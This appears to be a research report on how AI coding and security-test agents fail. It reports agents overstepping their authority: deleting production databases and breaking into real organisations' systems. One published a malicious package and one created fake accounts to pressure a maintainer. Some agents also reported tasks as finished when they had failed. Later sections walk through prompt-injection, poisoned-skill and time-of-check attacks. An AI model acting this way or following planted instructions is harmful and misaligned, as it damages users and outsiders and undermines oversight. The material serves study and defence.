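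A shell command passes through five layers, which Yang and colleagues call hops. Suppose a price table contains stray `\t` sequences (a backslash followed by the letter t), and the agent wants to replace each with a space. It uses the text editor `sed`, in which a double backslash stands for one literal backslash:

```
sed -i 's/\\t/ /g' prices.tsv
```

On Windows, Claude Code runs such commands through Git Bash, a version of the Unix shell Bash that can merge a pair of backslashes into one. In this made-up example, the call would change as follows:

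| Hop | What happens | Pattern after this hop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness extracts the command from the model's structured call. | `\\t` |
| Host wrapper | The harness passes the command to Git Bash, which merges the two backslashes. | `\t` |
| Shell parse | Bash splits the command into a program and its arguments. | `\t` |
| Process interface | The operating system hands the arguments to `sed`. | `\t` |
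| Target parser | `sed` interprets the pattern. | a tab character |

The command now removes the tabs that separate the table's columns and leaves the stray sequences in place. `sed` reports no error, and the correct command still appears in the trajectory.

To find such changes in old logs, the researchers launched each call the same way again, but replaced the receiving program with a stand-in that recorded the text it received and executed nothing. This was safer than rerunning the commands, some of which would delete or publish things. They then used the receiving program's parser to determine whether the original and received texts meant the same thing. Comparing only the characters would count too many changes, because Bash reads `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` as the same word.

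### How often calls changed

The main set of logs contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows. Yang and colleagues focused on "exposed" calls, whose text could be vulnerable. A Bash call counts as exposed if it has an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters.

| Calls | Changed | Share |
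|---|---|---|
| Exposed Bash calls, Claude Code | 902 of 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed calls through PowerShell, another Windows shell | 297 of 4,491 | 6.6% |
| All recorded shell calls | 1,199 of 47,828 | 2.5% |

Before the researchers installed a repair, 663 calls with altered backslashes ran. In 535 of them (80.7%), the wrong action ran without any reported error. These silent changes may not all have caused harm, because a changed search pattern may still find the right line. Git Bash also cut off very long commands, but all 11 cut commands that ran failed with an error.

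Only 2.5% of all calls changed, and the changed calls were all in 65 of the 261 sessions.

The 12.0% rate may be higher than other users would see. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, all silently. On Linux, Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and OpenCode changed none of the calls tested. All ten harnesses in the study changed a call on at least one operating system, so the weakness is widespread. But for some harnesses the evidence comes from 20 deliberately awkward inputs, which don't measure how often the problem affects each product's users.

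### Failures blamed on the model

When a changed call does produce an error, the error message can also mislead, because it refers to the agent's own text. Among the production calls, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. Yang and colleagues traced 306 of these to the path between the model and the program, 84 to the model, and 36 to another program that the command had started.

Two people then labelled a sample of failures and agreed on the cause of 102. The path had caused 56 of these. A language model that read the trajectories attributed 97 of the 102 (95.1%) to the agent's model. Two other judging methods identified about half of the path's failures, but they also attributed to the path 20 of the 46 failures it had not caused. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. A stronger one would face the same difficulty, because the trajectory doesn't contain the text that the program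 received.

The researchers sampled only failures with a visible error and drew separately from each of their own categories. The sample shows that judges misplace blame, but "more than half" is not an estimate of the path's share of all agent failures. Studies that label failed benchmark runs may contain the same misplaced blame wherever a harness altered a command.

Another experiment shows why a better model wouldn't remove these errors. Thirteen models had to save a change to a program's code with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the command changed when Windows launched it, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent still reported that it had finished.

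A more capable agent might recover more often after an error message. In the production sessions, agents recovered from 162 of the 306 path-caused failures by trying again, which took two to eight steps. But after most of the backslash changes, they had no reason to try again.

### Delivering the call unchanged

The researchers' fix, INTACT, sends the command by a route where the faulty layer doesn't interpret it. For Claude Code on Windows, it saves the command in a file and has Bash read the file, so the backslashes never pass through the wrapper. If no safe route exists, it blocks the call and reports what did not run.

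To test the repair, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, which triggered a change in only one version. They took 173 pairs in which an agent had passed the harmless version and failed the other after a changed call. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions with the repair in place, 137 of the failed versions (79.2%) succeeded. The repair fixed none of 187 similar failures in which no call had changed, so it doesn't simply make tasks easier. In 12 of the 36 remaining failures, the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

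One fault can hide another. In a PowerShell launch with two faulty layers, repairing only the first fixed 31 of 69 failures and repairing only the second fixed none, but repairing both fixed all 69.

Models did not do significantly better on chains of dependent calls when the researchers showed them the text they had sent and the text the program had received, so this information was no substitute for the repair. In the production sessions, the repair rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed and added only about 4 milliseconds to each call it handled. Across the benchmark tasks, agents used 2.4 times as many tokens per completed task without it.

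### Irreversible actions and human oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often deployed agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude classified each call based on its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

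| Claude's classification | Share of calls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% | The action may have been simulated. |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% | Some safeguards are not visible in the context. |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% | Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none. |

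Anthropic did not report the share of all consequential actions, which would also include reversible changes such as file edits. The 0.8% corresponds to about 8,000 calls in the sample. In Waghmare and Sufi's survey, by contrast, more than a fifth of the tools were irreversible. The difference is probably due in part to agents using reading and editing tools much more often than other tools.

Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. The refund task needs only five calls, and at least one of them may be impossible to undo. A coding agent might make hundreds of calls without taking any irreversible action. Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, so long jobs like this count for more, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

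People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because it found in manual checks that Claude mostly erred by reporting human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, and Anthropic's data would not include that review.

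Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. This kind of oversight plausibly works for code, which people can usually test and restore, but interrupting an agent can't undo a payment it has already sent.

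Users who approve each step may not check much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. That check became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, so the figures may already be out of date.

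The same article reports harm only for sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. A model graded each session from 0, for a fully reversible local action, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged, so neither figure is a rate of harm in everyday use. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

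### An outside check on the oversight figures

Independent researchers can study some of the same behaviour in sessions that developers have made public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls from developers who installed a logging program.

Their results conflict with one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings, that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In the public sessions, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

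The results may differ partly because Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public projects, whereas Anthropic's data covered interactive use of the product in general. The two studies may also have defined a request for clarification differently. In Anthropic's data, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which a stricter definition might exclude.

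### Damage that developers noticed

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on errors and their consequences. It covers 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and another set of public logs. A language model searched these for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

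| Result of the episode | Share |
|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Impossible to tell, or no cost | 0.99% |

The 0.07% is 11 episodes, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. Nine of the 11 affected the shared project or something outside it, and in most, an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for example by publishing a release without confirmation.

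This frequency is rough, though its denominator is known. On a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity labels matched those of experts only 64% of the time, and a few wrong labels could change a count of 11 considerably. The count also leaves out serious damage that the developer repaired without telling the agent or discovered after the session ended. In 90.67% of episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone resolved the problem.

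Tang and colleagues attributed 11.11% of the episodes to agents acting before they had gathered enough information about the project. This category is broader than what this report calls premature action, because it includes agents that jumped to a wrong diagnosis without changing anything. They couldn't determine a cause in another 26.85%. Malformed commands or tool calls appeared in only 2.87% of episodes, and the harness may have caused some of those.

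Complaints are a poor guide to skipped checks and unnecessary calls, because developers have little reason to object to a skipped check if the code works, or to a needless search that takes only a few seconds.

Much larger collections now exist, but nobody has labelled them for these errors. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The sessions averaged about 58 model calls, nearly all paired with a tool run, but the study measured computing load rather than mistakes.

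In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) released 635,886 sessions from public GitHub projects, with 28.5 million tool calls and their results. Developers did not have to opt in, and the collection includes failed sessions, so it should be less biased towards success than logs that people choose to publish. However, nearly all the sessions come from one Copilot agent, and the records often lack the comment or instruction file that would show what the developer wanted.

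That agent also works in a temporary copy of the project and usually submits its changes as a proposal, which a person can reject. Its logs can show how coding agents go wrong, but they provide little evidence about agents whose actions take effect at once. Even in Anthropic's broader sample, customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent of calls.

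## Incident reports of deleted data and unintended intrusions

The logs contain only a handful of cases of serious damage. Public accounts of accidents add more, and some list the agent's calls in order, so a reader can work out which check the agent skipped, what permission it had, and why the damage could or could not be repaired.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder published the fullest account the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

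1. The agent is doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it finds a credential mismatch.
2. It decides to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It looks for an access token and finds one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sends Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway asks for no confirmation, and the volume disappears along with its backups.

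The agent deleted the volume, which contained production data, without asking anyone or checking whether the staging and production environments shared it. The domain token allowed the deletion because Railway's tokens permitted every action its interface supported. Crane says PocketOS was not warned of this when it created the token.

Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so a single call deleted both. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's chief executive had replied within minutes that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But when Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

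PocketOS got its data back two days later (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*), but the agent could not have undone the deletion, and the recovery came too late for the customers who had arrived on Saturday to collect cars. Railway introduced a delay before deletions take effect (Particle.news, *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*).

Press accounts disagree about what the agent did. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it used a key for Amazon's cloud service, then went looking for the backups and deleted those too. In Crane's account, the agent made one call to Railway without knowing everything the call would delete. Crane's account is more credible because it is first-hand and reproduces the request, while Smith's article is based on an interview with the head of a company that sells tools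 for managing access keys.

### A comparison that emptied a database

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed the database of a personal web project. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post about the incident. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

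The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the production database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

The agent passed a wrong argument without checking which database the address belonged to. The mistake was easy to miss because a comparison sounds like a read-only action. A safeguard that judged commands by their names might also have allowed it.

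The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because Prisma rebuilt the database from an outdated description that didn't include them. Within minutes, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

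### Two accidents with weaker evidence

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* described a Reddit post in which an unnamed developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and the developer's account alone does not establish which check the agent skipped or what permission it had. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so someone watching the screen could at best have saved some of them. In the PocketOS incident, there was only one call to interrupt.

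The cause of the other accident is in dispute. Sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* after the production company gave it access to a server (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown and postponed the November premiere to the following year. But its programme director denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore points out that this denial doesn't rule out AI involvement.

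The programme director said that the backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again, though this will take time. A working backup would have prevented most of the loss, regardless of who or what deleted the files.

### Intrusions during security tests

In a security exercise, the agent has permission to attack, so it must check whether a target belongs to the exercise. Several models got this wrong in 2026 and entered the systems of real organisations.

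In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, and a longer assessment it published in September added a fourth.

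All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were connected to the internet because of a configuration error in environments built by an outside company, although their prompts described a simulation without internet access.

| Model | Why it attacked a real system | What it did | How it ended |
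|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It treated the real internet as part of the simulation. | It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model was preparing another when the session timed out. |
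| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It assumed that a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target was part of the exercise. | It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account. | In that run, the company's system stopped responding. |
| An internal research model | Its target had shut down, and it took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. | It broke into one company's system. | It recognised the company as real and stopped. |
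| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work. | It entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. | It used up its allowance of tokens. |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion only three times. Before publishing the package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

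Anthropic also restarted the run from earlier points with altered evidence. In restarts from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when it saw stronger signs of a real system. With or without those stronger signs, it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of restarts.

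Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but hardly ever addressed whether it had permission to attack. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference in its restarts. It went on accessing the company's system in 67% of them, compared with 69% before. The figure fell to 23% when a notice on the system stated that access was not permitted, and most of those restarts involved only reading. It fell to zero when the user prohibited access.

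Two of the models might have stopped if they had been able to. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task. The research model had no way to quit, but when Anthropic gave it one and restarted it from the point where its target had shut down, it quit within four turns every time. Its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases when restarted from that moment.

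Each restart began with a history in which the model had already taken steps towards the attack, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and language models graded most of the outcomes. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### The AI Security Institute's replay

In July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which attempted the exercise 43 times.

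In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the code was never accepted and that AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. This time, AISI had enabled internet access deliberately.

In August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They replaced the history with the summary the harness would normally produce in a long run, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting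 or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, or answered questions about its situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

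Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

The gap between statement and action resembles the one in the calculator experiments, where a model's internal state indicated that it needed a tool but it didn't call one. Here the consequences are much more serious, and the cause may be different. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor reasoning. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project had an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants.

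The replay seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a clear statement stopped the same model from uploading its package. The position of the information may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic found a similar effect with a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different runs and wording.

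### What an agent's apology is worth

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had verified nothing, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and much of the press coverage repeated it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* was more cautious because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

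Investigators can use the trajectory to check parts of such a reply, such as the statement that the agent never looked up which environments used the volume, but not the statement that it "guessed", because that is a claim about how the model reached its decision. A model asked to explain an incident has a record of what happened in its context, and it can write a plausible explanation from that record without access to the real cause.

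The models' answers depended on how Anthropic asked the question. When Anthropic interrupted the attack and asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

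### Error, misconduct or misconfiguration

The case for blaming configuration is that the agents could not have done the harm without the access they had. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have returned an error. If Anthropic's exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, the same attacks would not have reached real systems. The prompts for those exercises also told the models they had no internet access and never specified which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

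Outside observers made similar arguments. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases mainly as failures of containment. The software developer Simon Willison found the AISI attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the models had internet access and no cyber safeguards. AISI itself accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

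A harness failure can also look like disobedience by the agent. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the behavior to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

However, configuration can't explain why models behave differently in the same situation, and that difference is the best argument for calling some of the conduct misaligned. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Training seems to matter too. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. A version trained with a broader set of these exercises showed less biased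 reasoning, averaging 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. This conclusion is somewhat credible because a company has little incentive to blame its own model. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to conceal what they did in its four incidents, but it called the fake accounts in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty".

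The simulated comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models took severely harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

The remaining possibility is an ordinary tool-use error, in which the agent acts on a false assumption that one look-up would have corrected. This explanation fits the Prisma accident best. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 would have entered the address after identifying it as the production database's, and it reported the damage within minutes.

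The restarts can test this explanation by showing whether the agent stops once it has the missing fact. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped once it could read that it had no permission, so its attack looks largely like the result of a skipped check. Mythos 5 often continued after seeing strong evidence that its target was real, so a missing fact doesn't fully explain its conduct.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for PocketOS. The agent might have stopped if it had learned that the volume held production data. But it also made a deletion that nobody had requested, using a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose. Both actions would have been wrong even if the volume had held only test data.

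The explanations are compatible because one accident can have several necessary causes. In the deletion incidents, the agent's error started the accident, and broad permissions and poor backups largely determined how much data was lost. There is strong evidence that Mythos 5 acted in a misaligned way, but closing the internet connection would still have been the surest way to protect outsiders.

### Cases without a denominator

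None of the accounts of deleted data gives the number of similar tasks that agents completed safely, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The security tests do report totals, such as AISI's 10 of 122 runs, but the models in those runs had an offensive task and lacked safeguards that ordinary users have. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in everyday use. Logs are a better source for estimating how often these failures happen.

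Publicity also affects which accidents become known. A nine-second deletion that ends with a confession makes a good story, while a refund sent to the wrong customer probably never reaches the press. Corrections attract less attention than the first alarm. Crane's statement that three months of bookings were gone was still circulating after PocketOS had recovered its data. Claude models appear in most of the cases here, but that may reflect how many developers use them and how much Anthropic has disclosed, so the list can't be used to compare companies.

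Even the victims of an accident may not notice it. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, but few operators could search on that scale.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises the largest count, 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product for protecting data from agents. The count is useful as a lead for finding more cases, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Its value depends on how the compilers found the cases, whether they confirmed the agent's role in each, and whether they counted retellings of one accident separately. Whether the Swedish television season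 counts as a case, for example, would depend on whether the compilers believed the newspaper's sources or the broadcaster.

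## Security tests of hostile content and delayed effects

Security tests measure what happens when someone tries to mislead the agent, which nobody did in the deletion incidents. Tools give an attacker two openings. First, tool results enter the same context as the agent's instructions, so anyone who can write to an email, web page or file that the agent reads can put text in front of the model. Second, the agent acts with its user's permissions, so the program receiving a call can't distinguish one the user wanted from one an attacker caused.

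Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model reads both as one text and has to work out which parts to obey. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues call the failure to separate commands from data "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality* (2026).

### From planted text to a consequential action

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent will treat as an instruction. The attack is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the text arrives through a tool. An indirect attack on the refund agent could go like this:

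1. The attacker buys something and writes an instruction in a field that the shop stores with the charge, such as the delivery note.
2. An employee asks the agent to process the day's refund requests, and the agent looks up the charge.
3. The harness adds the result, including the note, to a context that already contains the employee's request and the company's rules.
4. The model treats the note as an instruction from the company.
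5. It requests a refund that the attacker isn't entitled to, and the harness runs the call with the company's permissions.
6. The payment tool reports success, and the run continues.

Even a careful agent has to make the look-up in step 2, so caution about facts doesn't prevent the exposure. The attack fails if the model ignores the note or a rule outside the model blocks the refund.

The harm can also come later, or through a change that the agent never sees:

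| When the harm appears | How the attacker causes it | Example in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Planted text in a tool result | The agent issues a false refund in the same run. |
| In later runs | Planted text in a tool's description or the agent's stored memory | The agent copies every refund notice to the attacker. |
| Between check and use | A change to the facts after the agent has verified them | The attacker gets the bank to reverse the charge after the eligibility check, and the agent refunds it as well. |

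### Current prompt-injection results

*AgentDojo* (2024), an early benchmark, tested agents' resistance to prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, chat and office environments. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest. More recent figures come from newer benchmarks and from system cards, the reports in which laboratories describe their tests of a model.

A test with a fixed list of attacks is easier to pass than one where the attacker can change tactics after failing. For Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate from Anthropic's system card for adaptive attacks on coding agents. VentureBeat reports browser results for Claude Opus 4.8, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures. The benchmark results in the table come from Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), who ran 13 models on the published attacks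 in AgentDyn, a 2026 test of injection during multi-step tasks.

| Model and test | Could the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Yes, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Yes, with 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Unclear | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | A model trained to find attacks wrote them | About 0.05% |
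| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | Unclear | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, AgentDyn | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentDyn | No | 87.2% |

The laboratory figures date from May to August 2026, so they don't cover Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Each company used its own attacks and environments, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. For its earlier GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested only known attacks, and only on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

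The success of an attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat's article on the older Claude Opus 4.6 reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the attacker had succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

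If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would already succeed about 90% of the time within 12 attempts. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. The success rate after repeated attempts is the relevant measure when an attacker can send many emails. The same model's 0% on AgentDyn shows that a perfect score against fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a model will fare against such an attacker.

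### Poisoned descriptions and memory

A tool's description is a good place to plant an instruction because the model reads it before choosing a call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets third-party tools supply their own descriptions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a study that identified poisoned descriptions as the main risk for MCP clients, the programs that connect an agent to these tools. Most of the seven clients tested did not scan descriptions for hidden instructions, but this doesn't show how often an agent would obey them.

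Skill files, which hold instructions for a type of task, carry a similar risk. Hu and colleagues ran a 2026 benchmark of malicious skill files, Skill-Inject, on the same 13 models. The attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 20.0% against GPT-5.4 and 69.7% against DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.4 had resisted every attack in AgentDyn, so its resistance to attacks in tool results didn't fully extend to skill files. One likely reason is that skill files are supposed to contain instructions, so a model can't reject a line just because it is an instruction.

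Malicious lines disguised as safety warnings had the lowest success rate, or tied for the lowest, in all 13 models, although the benchmark's designers had expected them to be the hardest to detect. Perhaps the safety wording made the models more careful.

Evidence on stored memory is more limited. The StateWise experiment showed that one false entry can cause many unsafe actions, but the researchers altered the memory themselves, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could alter it. The skill-file tests also don't show how many later runs a single poisoned file would affect.

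### When the facts change after the check

An agent can check the right fact and read it correctly, but still act wrongly if the fact changes before it acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It is an old problem in operating systems, where an attacker swaps a file after a program has checked it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of it in language-model agents.

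One study examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo that needed at least two tool calls. It labelled a task vulnerable if, in the correct sequence of calls, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. By this definition, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable. The study staged no attacks, so this count measures how common the pattern is, not how often anyone could exploit it.

Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

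- **Rewriting the request** to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls** for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences, but only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent wrote.
- **Fusing two tools into one** cut the average gap between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the chat environment.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These percentages probably include only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since the researchers had manually labelled 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. A drawback of fusing tools is that the model no longer reads the first result before the second call runs. A fused tool that checks and refunds a charge would be safe only if it refused to refund ineligible charges.

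Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested what happens when the facts change while an agent is deciding. They ran ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks.

All ten agents failed whenever a price, stock level or similar value changed, and whenever a login code or other time-limited step expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed, for example when an advertisement appeared over the intended link. The other three identified the link by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so an advertisement couldn't intercept the click. The benchmark counts actions on the wrong target or an outdated value, but doesn't measure any resulting damage.

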